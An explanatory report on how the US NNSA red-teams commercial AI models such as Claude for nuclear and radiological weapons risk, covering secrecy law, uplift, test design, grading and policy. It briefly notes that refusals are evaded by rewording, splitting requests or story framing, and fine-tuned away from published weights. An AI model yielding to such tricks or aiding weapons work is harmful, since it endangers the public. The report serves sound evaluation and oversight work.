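# Classified government testing of AI models for nuclear risk: how it is done and what its results can show

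## The agency, the secrets and the models

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy (DOE) responsible for nuclear weapons and nuclear security, has tested commercial artificial intelligence since 2024. Its experts question a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) to find out whether it could help someone build or misuse a nuclear or radiological weapon. They do this in a classified environment, meaning computers and premises approved for secret information, where only cleared people may work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed its participation in November 2024, when Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that the NNSA had been testing Claude since April.

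Neither the developer nor the government could run such a test alone. For most dangers, a developer can write the test and grade the answers itself. It can hire virologists or security researchers to write questions, then check the model's answers against published work or by running the code. But the answers to the most important questions about nuclear weapons are secret by law, so an engineer at the company who gets a page of confident-sounding weapons physics from the model cannot look up whether it is right. Anthropic says it went to the NNSA because the sensitivity of nuclear weapons information makes the risk hard for a private company to evaluate on its own.

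The government holds the classified nuclear information but does not build the AI models. For thirty years the NNSA was the leading customer for the world's fastest computers. In AI, however, industry spends far more and the government "can no longer set the pace", the agency's administrator, Brandon Williams, told a panel covered in FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*.

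### The NNSA and its laboratories

In the American arsenal, the NNSA is responsible for the part of a nuclear weapon that explodes, and the Pentagon for the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry it, as Williams explains in War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*. Three national laboratories do the science. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California design the explosive packages, and Sandia engineers most of what surrounds them. After eight decades of design work and test data, the people at these laboratories know which plausible ideas about nuclear weapons actually work.

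Someone who can judge an American warhead can also use that knowledge to judge a sketch found on a smuggler's laptop. NNSA (2017) described maintaining the stockpile and reducing nuclear threats abroad as closely connected missions because both rely on the same facilities and science.

Two NNSA offices deal with the risk that others will get nuclear weapons. The Office of Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation tries to stop the spread of materials, technology and expertise. The Office of Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation deals with adversaries who are already trying to get a weapon, and with the emergency if one succeeds. In 2021, about a year before chatbots built on language models reached the general public, NNSA's *Reducing Global Nuclear Threats* listed artificial intelligence among the emerging technologies that might shorten the time it takes to develop a nuclear weapon.

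The counterterrorism office does the work closest to AI testing. According to NNSA's *Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation*, it contains an Office of Nuclear Threat Science, whose specialists study improvised nuclear devices, "dirty bombs" (devices that scatter radioactive material), the weapons of proliferating states, and stockpile weapons that a state has lost control of. They also help intelligence agencies detect weapons work early. Judging whether a chatbot's answer would help a terrorist group build a weapon is closely related work. Wendin Smith, the official who spoke for the tests in 2024, was the NNSA's deputy undersecretary for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, which suggests that her office does the testing. She told Axios that there was a "national security imperative" in testing whether AI could generate outputs that pose nuclear or radiological risks.

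### What makes nuclear information secret

Officials classify most American secrets under an executive order, marking information whose release they decide would damage national security. Nuclear secrets have their own statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and their own legal category, Restricted Data. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning the design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", together with data on producing special nuclear material (roughly, plutonium and enriched uranium) and on using it to produce energy. The definition excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

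Information counts as Restricted Data because of its subject, even if the government didn't produce it, pay for it or ever see it. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* traces this to the first Atomic Energy Act, passed in 1946, which gave rise to the doctrine that nuclear information is "born classified". Under this doctrine, the information is classified as soon as it exists, without anyone having to mark it. A physicist who works out a weapon principle on her own at home has created Restricted Data, and the only decision left to the government is whether to release it.

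Current practice is milder but still reflects the doctrine. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, new information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is provisionally treated as such until DOE's Director of Classification decides whether to classify it. The director may do so only after finding that its release could reasonably be expected to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security", and may not classify it if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information that a private party generated without a government contract. The decision must be in writing, and the department must then announce the classification in the Federal Register.

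The courts have tested the government's power over privately assembled nuclear information once, and the case did not settle how far that power extends. In 1979 DOE obtained a temporary injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine about to print an article on the hydrogen bomb. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced the article together from public sources. The government argued that the information was still secret, but dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

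Morland's method closely resembles what a language model does with its training text, so the rules on combining facts matter here. Joining two unclassified facts in a particular way can produce a classified statement, and a large collection of harmless items can become classified through its "selection, arrangement, or completeness". A model could therefore in principle produce something that meets the definition of Restricted Data even if every document it learned from was open. How officials would treat such an output in law is less clear, since the rules on private information were written with people and companies in mind.

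The same regulation gives a rough idea of what is open and what is secret. It presumes that basic physics and chemistry are open, as are civilian power reactors (except uranium enrichment technology) and general descriptions of how nuclear material is made. It presumes that detailed designs of nuclear explosives, including retired weapons, are secret, as are the details of the critical steps in making the material. Open and secret information often cover the same subject at different levels of detail. A test that asked a model only for general descriptions would therefore cover information available in any good library.

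Restricted Data has three classification levels, based on the harm disclosure could cause. Top Secret applies when disclosure could cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, Secret when it could cause "serious damage", and Confidential when it could cause "undue risk", the minimum for classification.

To see any of this information, a person needs a clearance and a need-to-know, which is a reason arising from their own work. The Department of Energy has its own names for its clearances, Q and the lower-level L, because they give access to Restricted Data and nuclear material as well as other classified information. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's version of the rule, which FindLaw reproduces, a Q holder may see Secret Restricted Data, but an L holder may see only Confidential Restricted Data. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *The DOE Personnel Clearance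 Process*, applicants must be US citizens aged at least 18, federal investigators look into their backgrounds, and the NNSA decides whether to grant the clearance. The laboratory learns the decision but not the reasons. Foreign nationals cannot apply, even if they know a great deal about the model under test.

Cooperation with a company is also awkward because people with access to Restricted Data may not confirm or deny that something in the open literature is classified or technically accurate. Such a comment would itself reveal information. The rule is meant for publications, but the same reasoning applies to a model's answers. If an NNSA physicist told a developer that answers 3 and 17 were correct and the rest were wrong, the developer would know which answers to discard.

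### How a language model comes by knowledge

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. In the main stage of training, the model processes a vast quantity of text, much of it from the web, books and scientific papers, and predicts each word fragment from the text before it. After each batch of predictions, a computer adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct fragments more likely. The finished model consists of these weights and contains no store of documents that someone could search for a forbidden page.

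A model can usually reproduce facts that appear in many places in its training text, but it may garble or omit a fact that appeared once, in an obscure report. It also learns methods, such as how to solve a type of equation or write a simulation, and can apply them to problems that were not in the text.

Commercial models are trained on open and licensed material, so the working assumption is that their training data contains no classified information. That is probably close to true, but leaked information remains classified, and the Code of Federal Regulations acknowledges that the open literature may contain some. The training data of a model trained on much of the web may therefore include classified information, mixed with a far larger amount of error and invention and not labeled as genuine.

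A model can also gain knowledge after its initial training. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data, changes the weights again, and a developer or a customer can use it to teach the model a specialism. With a search tool, the model sends out a query and uses the text that comes back in its answer, but its weights don't change. The same is true when a user pastes a document into the conversation. What a model can do for someone therefore depends on both its weights and the information that person can give it, directly or through tools. A test of the model alone shows only what it can do without that information.

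### Refusing and being unable

After its main training, a model will continue almost any text, including a request for something dangerous. Developers therefore add refusal training, in which they show the model examples of harmful requests and reward it for declining them, until it usually declines that kind of request. They also have to avoid making the model too cautious because, as Anthropic points out, it would then refuse to help a student with nuclear engineering coursework.

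Refusal training mostly changes what a model does with its knowledge and does not reliably remove that knowledge. People regularly get round refusals by rewording a request, splitting it into innocent-looking parts or presenting it as part of a story. Anyone who has the model's weights can also fine-tune the refusals away at modest cost, and anyone can get the weights once a developer publishes them.

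A model may also be unable to help because its weights contain nothing useful on the subject. Rewording the question will not change that, but a search tool, further training or next year's model might supply the missing information.

A model trained to refuse questions on weapon design will decline them whether it could have answered well or would only have given a plausible but wrong answer. A refusal is therefore very weak evidence about ability, in either direction. To learn what the model could do, a tester has to get past the refusal, either through prompting or by using a version from which the developer has removed it. *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) allowed for this by directing DOE to test models both as they stand and, where appropriate, with fine-tuning or other changes that might improve their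 performance.

The NNSA has seen that a model's refusals can be adjusted. In War on the Rocks, Williams describes how laboratory engineers used a commercial frontier model to design a flight test vehicle, an instrument-carrying stand-in for a warhead. The laboratories run the model on isolated classified computers, under a licence that has the model's "guardrails" configured for national security work. He says a member of the public could not get the same service. But if the difference lies in the guardrails and the access, it is weak evidence of what the public version is unable to do.

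### The question

Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it behave harmfully or produce harmful output. In nuclear red-teaming, experts with security clearances play the part of someone who wants a weapon. They question the model, rephrase their requests and follow up, then judge whether anything it produced would have helped. A negative result, as in medicine, is a clear one, meaning the experts found no output of concern. It is reassuring if the test was sound.

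The results of the NNSA's tests are mostly not public. Axios reported that Anthropic would not disclose the findings of its pilot, given the sensitivity of the subject. Outsiders who do hear that a test found no cause for concern will usually not learn the questions, the answers or the standard that the experts applied.

When cleared experts probe a model and find nothing dangerous, the result could have several explanations. The model may have had nothing dangerous to offer, or it may have refused to provide what it had. The experts may have asked about the wrong things, or asked about the right things in a way that did not draw out the model's best answers. Critics add that a model never trained on secrets would probably have passed anyway, so the result shows little about how good the test was.

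## What counts as a nuclear risk from an AI model

The official description of what to test for comes from a 2024 memorandum, in which Biden directed DOE to test whether AI models could "generate or exacerbate nuclear and radiological risks". The memorandum does not explain that phrase, but it calls for evaluations of a model's nuclear "knowledge, capabilities, and implications", which at least separates what a model can recite from what it can do. Testers need a more definite description of the risk, because a question written to detect a leaked secret won't show whether a model can help an engineer solve a problem.

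The phrase could cover at least four things. A model could disclose a secret that was in its training data. It could compile public facts into something that officials would classify, or work out something that no public source contains. It could also give practical help with steps that were never secret. The memorandum does not list these risks, but each needs a different test and a different definition of a positive result.

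### Secrets, compilations, discoveries and help

The memorandum comes closest to naming disclosure. It requires DOE to send the President a yearly assessment recommending any corrective action, including steps to "prevent unauthorized disclosure of restricted data". To test for disclosure, a cleared expert asks the model questions whose answers are in classified documents, then checks its answers against those documents. A detail counts as disclosed if it matches the classified record and the model is unlikely to have guessed it, as with an exact figure or an internal name. The detail need not help anyone build a weapon. For example, the Code of Federal Regulations presumes that information on where particular American weapons are deployed is secret, so a model that repeated it would have disclosed a secret.

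Classification officers disagree about whether compiling public facts can produce a secret. Quist (1991), then the classification officer at a DOE site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, argued in *Classification of Compilations of Information* that merely gathering facts cannot. He reasoned in part that if releasing one unclassified item does no damage, releasing a thousand does none either. On this view, if a compilation does reveal a secret, either someone failed to classify one of the pieces or the compiler added something, such as the expert judgment to pick out the reliable reports.

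The current regulation is less strict about collections than Quist is, but his version is more useful to a tester because it identifies what the compiler has to contribute. The tester can ask the model for an account of a subject on which the open sources disagree, and cleared experts can check whether it chose correctly between them. An account that keeps what is true and leaves out the errors might count as a hit, even if every sentence in it has already been published, but a reading list would not.

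Working something out means reaching a correct result that no public source contains. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren gave the example of the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the yield of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. To test whether a model can do this, the experts set it a problem whose answer is known to the NNSA but missing from the open literature. If the NNSA didn't know the answer either, the experts would have to do the calculation themselves to check the model's result. One correct answer among ten contradictory ones would be weak evidence that the model had worked anything out, although a user able to check all ten might still benefit.

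Some tasks fall between compiling information and working it out. For example, an evaluator could ask a model to fill in the blacked-out passages of a document. The memorandum states that AI systems have already shown they can "extract previously inaccessible insight from redacted and anonymized data", and tells agencies to consider this when they decide what to declassify.

Practical help includes fixing a simulation that keeps crashing, diagnosing faulty equipment or planning a team's work. Comparing the model's answers with classified documents is of little use for this kind of help, because the answers contain nothing secret. The evaluator has to give people a task and measure whether those with the model finish it more often, or sooner, than those without it. A difference large enough to matter counts as a hit. Experts with security clearances are still useful for choosing the tasks,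 because they know which steps have delayed weapons programmes.

### The Progressive case

The dispute over Howard Morland's hydrogen bomb article shows how hard it can be to tell these apart. The magazine's lawyers said the article contained only public data that any diligent seeker could find. The government replied that it could restrict even public information once someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it, and that the core of the article had never been published before. Warren granted the injunction in March 1979. He found that the article contained concepts he could not locate in the public realm, and he gave weight to Morland's skill in telling relevant information from irrelevant. If Warren was right, Morland had done more than compile information, and had perhaps worked something out.

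It then emerged that officials had declassified two reports by mistake, and that these had been available in the public section of the Los Alamos library for several years. The government conceded that one of them revealed the three concepts it had called the essential secret of the bomb. In a document read out in a broadcast archived by Minnesota Public Radio (MPR, 1979), it also conceded that a competent scientist who had read that report would learn nothing significant from Morland's article.

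Warren still kept the injunction in place. In his second ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), he held that releasing the reports by mistake had not put them in the public domain. He also dismissed the newspaper and magazine articles that the defence cited, because they mentioned some of the right ideas only as speculation and alongside others that might not matter, whereas Morland's account was accurate, detailed and complete. The magazine printed the article that November, after the government had dropped the case, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. Some twenty years later, Morland wrote that one of his purposes had been to argue that "nuclear bomb secrets are a hoax".

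If a language model had existed in 1978 and had written Morland's article word for word, it would have disclosed a secret if the library reports were in its training data. If it had learned only from encyclopaedias and magazines, it would have compiled the article or worked part of it out. An evaluator who saw only the text could not tell which had happened without searching the training data, which the developer holds. The difference matters because removing a leaked report before training the next model will not stop a model that can work out the same information from ordinary physics.

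### A correct, public and useful answer

An answer that contains no secrets but still helps someone trying to build a bomb is a harder case for a tester. Reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel, is one way a country can get material for a bomb. The Code of Federal Regulations nevertheless presumes that reprocessing technology is unclassified, except for anything that reveals classified production rates or inventories. A model that explained reprocessing clearly and correctly to an engineer in a covert weapons programme could help the programme without disclosing a secret, discovering anything, or compiling information that a textbook author hadn't already compiled.

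A test designed to find secrets would not flag this answer. A test of practical help might flag it, but only if the engineer could not have found the same explanation about as easily in a book. A chemistry student could ask the same question and get the same answer with no harm done, so the danger of the answer depends on who is asking and what else that person has.

### Uplift

Uplift is how much further a person gets with the model than with the other means available to them, which are the baseline. The word "exacerbate" already implies a baseline, since it means making a risk worse than it would otherwise have been. The government's concession about the library report was also a judgment of uplift, namely that the article added nothing significant for a scientist who had read the report. Warren was considering readers who had not read it, and he thought the article added a great deal for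 them.

The idea of uplift is much older than AI. Quist explains that one reason to classify technical data is to make an adversary spend its own resources getting them. He mentions a guideline from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, which counted 15 person-years of work as a "substantial effort". In effect, this was a threshold for uplift, measured in labour saved.

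For a chatbot, the baseline might be a search engine and a good library, a hired specialist, or another chatbot. If a free model of similar ability is already available, a new one adds little uplift over it, even if the two together have made the task much easier than it was five years ago. A developer who always compares new models with the latest rival could release a series that each add very little, while the total uplift keeps growing.

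The risk depends just as much on who uses the model. A state programme has trained people, money and often a civilian nuclear industry, so its main gain from a model is likely to be time. Warren doubted that Morland's article was a "do-it yourself" guide, but he thought it could let a medium-sized nation move faster by sparing it "blind alleys". He recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s had overlooked a basic point about chain reactions for about a year. A small group lacks specialists, so a model that can stand in for one might let it make progress where it would otherwise fail. A person working alone lacks nearly everything, and could learn a lot from a model and still be nowhere near a nuclear explosive.

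### What knowledge can't supply

A nuclear explosive needs fissile material, in practice plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a model cannot supply any. Enriching uranium or producing plutonium requires industrial facilities that are expensive and hard to hide. The alternative is to steal the material or buy it from someone who has stolen it. Warren similarly said that the hydrogen bomb required "a large, sophisticated industrial capability" as well as talented scientists, and that nobody could build one in a basement.

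The difficulty of getting nuclear material limits the uplift a model can give. If a group has a chance *m* of getting enough material and a chance *d* of then building a working device, its overall chance of success is *m* × *d*. Advice from a model that raises *d* to *d*′ gives an uplift of *m* × (*d*′ − *d*). In an invented example, a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the material, and the model's advice raises its chance of then building the device from 10% to 30%. The uplift is 0.02 percentage points. For a state that already has the material, the same advice would give an uplift of 20 percentage points.

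This simple model probably understates the danger in two ways. It treats the two chances as independent, but a group that believes it has a workable design has more reason to look for material. It also leaves *m* unchanged, although an AI model might help with producing or acquiring the material, which a test that covered only weapon design would miss. Even 2 in 10,000 is not obviously negligible when the outcome is a nuclear explosion in a city.

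Radiological devices differ from nuclear explosives because they don't need fissile material. They scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and the sources used in hospitals and industry are far more common than plutonium. Such a device would do much less harm than a nuclear explosive, mostly through contamination, fear and the cost of cleaning up. Restricted Data covers atomic weapons and special nuclear material, so it probably excludes much of what someone would need to know to make a radiological device. Checking a model for nuclear secrets would therefore be a poor test for this risk. An individual or small group might gain more from a model here than with a nuclear explosive, mainly through practical help, but a state with a weapons programme would have little use for that help.

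### Naming the threat

Developers rarely say which of these possibilities worries them, according to Oliver Stephenson, an AI specialist at the Federation of American Scientists. He wants them to name the threat they have in mind when they announce nuclear safeguards (Gault, 2025, *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, WIRED).

Anthropic's announcement, *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, supports his point. It warns that models might give users "dangerous technical knowledge in ways that could threaten national security". It names nuclear weapons development by "bad actors" as the concern, but doesn't say whether these are governments, terrorist groups or individuals, how sophisticated a weapon they would want, or what they could manage without Claude. Readers have to fill in these details themselves. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) gave conversations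 about building nuclear reactors as an example of the "concerning" kind, although Anthropic had listed nuclear energy among the benign subjects. A covert reactor could be a serious concern if the user is a state but hardly one if the user is a lone amateur.

Anthropic has since become somewhat more specific about the type of harm. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) describes an advertisement for an analyst of "Radiological & Nuclear Harms", and a company spokesperson said that such job titles are meant to name the exact harm. But the title still covers both radiological and nuclear devices, which are very different, and every possible user.

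A stated threat model would specify the user, the resources and material that user already has, the device, and the step the AI model might help with. It would also specify how the user would get access to the AI model, whether through the public version with its refusals intact or through stolen weights, as well as the baseline and how much uplift would be too much. Outsiders could then dispute any of these points. For example, a developer might say it is worried about a state with a civilian reactor and trained engineers using a stolen model to shorten a covert programme. The baseline would be the same engineers with textbooks and last year's free models, and the developer would treat a year saved as unacceptable.

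One reasonable argument for publishing less is that an adversary could learn from a detailed threat model which steps the government considers hardest. The Biden memorandum also calls for tests that use "relevant classified threat information", so the NNSA may well have a precise threat model that it cannot share with the public, or perhaps even with the developer.

That would justify withholding the details, but it is a weak reason for leaving out the kind of user. The government already publishes such distinctions in its classification rules. The Code of Federal Regulations requires officials deciding whether new information should be secret to consider whether it would help potential adversaries, in context mainly states, by "significantly assisting" them towards a nuclear weapon capability. A separate criterion covers terrorists, and for them the information need only "assist". The rules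 also distinguish developing a weapon from producing the material, and list using special nuclear material in a terrorist attack as a separate concern. A developer could be at least that specific without revealing anything sensitive.

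## How the classified tests are run and who authorises them

Most public information about the NNSA's tests comes from a few short passages by Anthropic and from Biden's 2024 memorandum telling DOE what kind of testing to set up. These sources cover the beginning and end of a test better than the middle. The classification rules and Anthropic's detailed descriptions of biological weapons tests help fill that gap, although the NNSA may not run its tests the same way as the biological ones.

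### Which models, and when

Anthropic says that in April 2024 it became the first frontier developer to evaluate a model, Claude 3 Sonnet, with the NNSA and the DOE laboratories in a Top Secret environment. By November the NNSA had access to the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot programme that Axios expected to run through February 2025. Anthropic had released that model in June, so finishing the tests was not a condition of its release.

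Anthropic's statements differ on when the partnership began. The system card for Claude Opus 4 (the safety report published with the model) dates the "formal partnership" with the NNSA to February 2024, while Anthropic's 2025 announcement of nuclear safeguards gives the month as April. Most likely, the two sides reached an agreement in February and the NNSA began testing in April, since getting a commercial model onto Top Secret computers would probably take some weeks. This is an inference, and the April date may be a looser description of the same events.

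The testing continued after the pilot. In August 2025 Anthropic described a year of red-teaming by NNSA staff and said it was still working with the agency on evaluations. It is less clear which later models the NNSA has tested. The passage on nuclear risk in the Claude Opus 4 card refers only to "our AI models", which does not establish whether the NNSA tested Opus 4 before its release, afterwards or not at all. DOE scientists did try Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, at an event called the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam. But Anthropic described the event as going "beyond security testing", and the scientists were there mostly to see how well the model handled their own research problems.

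### Getting the model onto classified computers

People normally use Claude by sending text over the internet to computers that Anthropic or a cloud company runs. An NNSA expert cannot send a classified question this way, because it would reach computers and people without clearance. The model therefore has to run on computers approved for classified information. Axios reported that Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, to prepare Claude for government use.

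The transfer probably means copying the model's weights, and the software that runs them, onto computers with no connection to the public internet. Each extra copy of the weights increases the developer's risk of theft. Biden's memorandum called for "technical and legal tooling" to make such transfers fast and secure. The legal part presumably covers who may handle the weights, what the testers may do with them and what happens to the copy afterwards.

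Isolation also affects what the test can measure, because a model on an isolated network cannot search the live web as the public version can. The testers could load documents onto the classified computers for the model to search. Anthropic gives the model search and research tools for the knowledge questions in its own biology tests. Its descriptions of the NNSA's tests do not mention such tools, so the experts may have tested Claude without them.

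The developer also has to decide which version of the model to hand over. For biology tests, Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version, with the safeguards removed, when it has one. It has not said in these accounts whether the NNSA received such a version or the public one, with its refusals intact.

### Why the questions may be secret

Some of the experts' questions probably draw on what intelligence agencies know about real weapons programmes and terrorist groups, as Biden's memorandum intended.

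A test question can be secret even if it contains nothing about how to build a weapon. Suppose an intelligence agency has learned that a foreign programme has failed for two years to fix a fault in one machine. A tester who wants to know whether Claude could have helped would describe the fault to it. Anyone who read that prompt would learn what the agency knows about the programme, and might work out how the agency found out.

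A prompt can also reveal a secret through its assumptions. If an expert asks the model to choose between two published figures, a reader learns that the difference matters. If 200 of a test set's 500 prompts concern the same step, a reader can guess that the government considers that step the hardest. The rules on compilations could therefore make the whole set classified even if each prompt is harmless.

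Anthropic says the NNSA gave it example prompts, which it used to write test cases for the nuclear classifier (an automatic filter) it built with the agency. The NNSA must therefore have written or chosen some prompts that people without clearance could see. These are probably the less revealing ones, so they are a poor guide to the rest.

One advantage of secrecy is that it helps keep a test out of training data. The questions and answers of a public test can end up in the next model's training text, and that model may then score well because it has seen them. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says it is confident that contaminated training data does not explain the results of two biology tests that use unpublished material. A test set that stays on classified computers should have the same protection.

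### Human probing, automated tests and trials

Human red-teaming is the best-documented part of the procedure. NNSA staff questioned Claude models in a secure environment for about a year. Anthropic does not describe these sessions, but it does describe similar ones in biology. Deloitte consultants with extensive biosecurity experience held long conversations with the ordinary and helpful-only versions of Claude over three days. They looked for points where the model's help would fall short for someone trying to make a weapon. They then wrote a detailed report, rather than giving a score, on whether releasing the model without stronger safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk.

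An NNSA session probably works in much the same way, with weapons scientists asking the questions. An expert can notice that an answer is nearly right and press the model on the missing part, as a determined user would. But this method takes a lot of the expert's time. It also makes models hard to compare, because the conversations will differ and the expert may have learned better ways to ask.

Automated tests are easier to repeat. A program gives the model a fixed list of questions, records the answers and compares them with an answer key. Biden told DOE to create such tests, update them regularly and build an interface for human red-teaming. Those instructions are not evidence of what the NNSA has built.

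On an automated multiple-choice test of 100 questions with four options each, a model that knows nothing will get about 25 right by guessing. A model that knows *k* of the answers and guesses the others will score about *k* + (100 − *k*)/4, so a score of 40 suggests that it knows about 20. The danger depends on which answers it knows. If all 20 are in textbooks, the score shows little danger, but even two correct answers about a closely guarded step might be serious.

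Testers therefore need to decide beforehand what score would worry them. For one biology test, Anthropic had experts write 33 questions about biological weapons and compared the model's answers with those of people at different levels of training. The model would have reached the danger threshold if it had matched or beaten human experts on more than 80% of the questions, or at least 27. Claude Opus 4 did so on 17. A nuclear test could work the same way, but its threshold and score might not be public.

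Anthropic ran a trial in biology to measure uplift directly, which red-teaming and lists of questions don't do. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only basic internet resources and others with Claude as well. Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% without Claude and 63% with Claude Opus 4, about two and a half times as high.

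A nuclear version of this trial would be awkward to run in a classified environment. Participants would need security clearances, but they would also have to know little about weapons to stand in for amateurs. The NNSA could find such people among the computer specialists and administrators at its laboratories, although an office worker at Los Alamos may have picked up more about weapons than the average person. It could also hold the trial somewhere unclassified and take the finished plans to cleared graders, but a participant might then write something classified on an ordinary computer. Anthropic's accounts of its work with the NNSA do not mention such a trial.

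### Grading the answers

The answer key is the part of the test most likely to be Restricted Data, because the answer to a question about weapon design may contain the information that the test is meant to help keep from the public. Graders must therefore have clearances and a need-to-know, and an expert on one part of a weapon may not be entitled to see the answers about another.

The model's answers may also be classified if they contain anything that fits the definition of Restricted Data. The experts' marks may be classified too, because they confirm what is true. The testers presumably treat all records of a session as classified until someone has reviewed them. Running the test any other way would be very hard, since nobody knows in advance which answers will be correct.

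Grading long answers also takes judgment. Two physicists may disagree about whether an explanation with one serious mistake would still help someone. Anthropic had this problem with its 33-question biology test. Two older Claude models had each beaten the experts on 18 of the questions, but Claude Opus 4 scored slightly lower than both, and the company concluded that human grading made the test unreliable. The NNSA can have several cleared experts grade the same answers, but the developer cannot check their work.

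### What the developer gets back

To protect nuclear information, the NNSA gives Anthropic "only high-level metrics and guidance", according to the Claude Opus 4 card. The metrics could be overall scores, comparisons with earlier models or ratings for broad subjects, but Anthropic does not say which. Anthropic says the NNSA also gave it a list of risk indicators, which are topics and technical details that mark a conversation as possibly about weapons development. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed sharing. To make it usable by engineers without clearances, the agency probably left out some details of what its experts had learned in secret.

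Anthropic then has to decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards. The same card sets out the standard it uses, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. It reaches the higher one if it could substantially help a moderately well-resourced state programme. The standard is more specific about the user than Anthropic's nuclear announcement. It also compares each model with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2023, so small gains from one model to the next still add up.

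For nuclear weapons, however, Anthropic cannot apply the standard itself, because it runs no nuclear tests and relies on its partners' assessments. If the NNSA told it that a model had scored "low", Anthropic would need to know whether that meant low for a student or for a state. The guidance it receives may include that information. The card credits the British government's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart with analysing chemical risks, but names only the NNSA as a tester for nuclear risks.

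### Biden's instructions to the Energy Department

The NNSA had been testing Claude for six months when Biden made the work a formal duty in October 2024. His memorandum, NSM-25, divided the testing of frontier models among several agencies. The AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, was to lead unclassified testing for most dangers, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The memorandum assigned testing for nuclear risk to DOE instead, and classified cyber testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence and code-breaking.

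Commerce was still the government's main contact with AI developers. All agencies had to send their results to the institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy allowed. If an agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute was to be the main channel for telling the developer. A serious nuclear finding could therefore have reached the developer through Commerce, although Anthropic describes getting its nuclear results from the NNSA.

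Under section 3.3(f)(iii), DOE had 120 days, until 21 February 2025, to "seek to develop the capability" to test models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks. Its facilities had to be able to run both classified and unclassified tests and to use Restricted Data. They also had to accept models from several sources, including government, commercial and open-weight models (whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download).

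DOE then had until 22 April 2025 to complete its initial evaluations of a frontier model. It had to finish them within 30 days of the model becoming available to the NNSA "at an appropriate classification level", so the 30 days began only once the model was on suitable computers. Three months spent agreeing on legal terms or moving the weights would not count towards that limit, and a company planning a release could therefore wait much longer than 30 days.

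Thirty days is short for human red-teaming, which is probably why the memorandum also called for automated tests. An agency could run those in the first days and then have the experts focus on the subjects where the model did well.

The memorandum requires testing models both with and without fine-tuning. If the NNSA fine-tunes a model on Restricted Data, the modified model could reproduce some of that data, so the NNSA would presumably have to treat it as classified and could not give it back to the developer. The developer might learn only that some change to its model had made it more dangerous.

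DOE had to send the President an assessment of its tests by 21 July 2025 and at least once a year after that. The assessment had to summarise the findings for each model, recommend whether corrective action was needed, and include a "concise statement regarding the adequacy" of the scientific tools and methods behind the tests. DOE was therefore judging its own methods, and it was not required to publish any of the assessment.

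The memorandum describes the classified testing as voluntary for developers. DOE could test a commercial model only if the company supplied it or had already published the weights.

All these deadlines fell after Donald Trump returned to office. When the tests became public in November 2024, Axios wondered whether they would survive the change of government. They continued for at least the first seven months of his term. On his first day, Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI that had led to NSM-25, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But he left the memorandum in force for more than 16 months.

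### The order to stop using Anthropic's products

On 27 February 2026 Trump told every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology", but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. The dispute was over Anthropic's refusal, reported by Fortune (2026), to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, not over nuclear testing. The following week the Pentagon formally told Anthropic that it considered the company and its products a "supply chain risk", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

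DOE's dealings with Anthropic went beyond the tests. Claude was available throughout Lawrence Livermore (Axios, *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*, 2026). Anthropic had also announced a multi-year partnership with DOE on scientific research, and had listed the nuclear classifier among the two organisations' past projects. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem by email that DOE was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026).

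The NNSA's statement left open whether it had to stop testing Claude. An expert who types questions into a model is literally using it. But the agency tests Claude because the public can use it, whether or not the government is a customer. Ending the tests would not reduce the nuclear risk from Claude, and the government would know less about that risk.

The order could have interfered with the tests even if DOE wanted to continue. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do business with Anthropic. Read literally, this would apply to a cloud company that hosts Claude on classified computers and also works for the military. MeriTalk noted that it was unclear how widely the government would apply Trump's order, though agencies were already removing Anthropic's products. In March, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House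 was preparing an executive order to formalise the removal, and that Anthropic was suing the Pentagon over the supply-chain designation.

### The agreements with other developers

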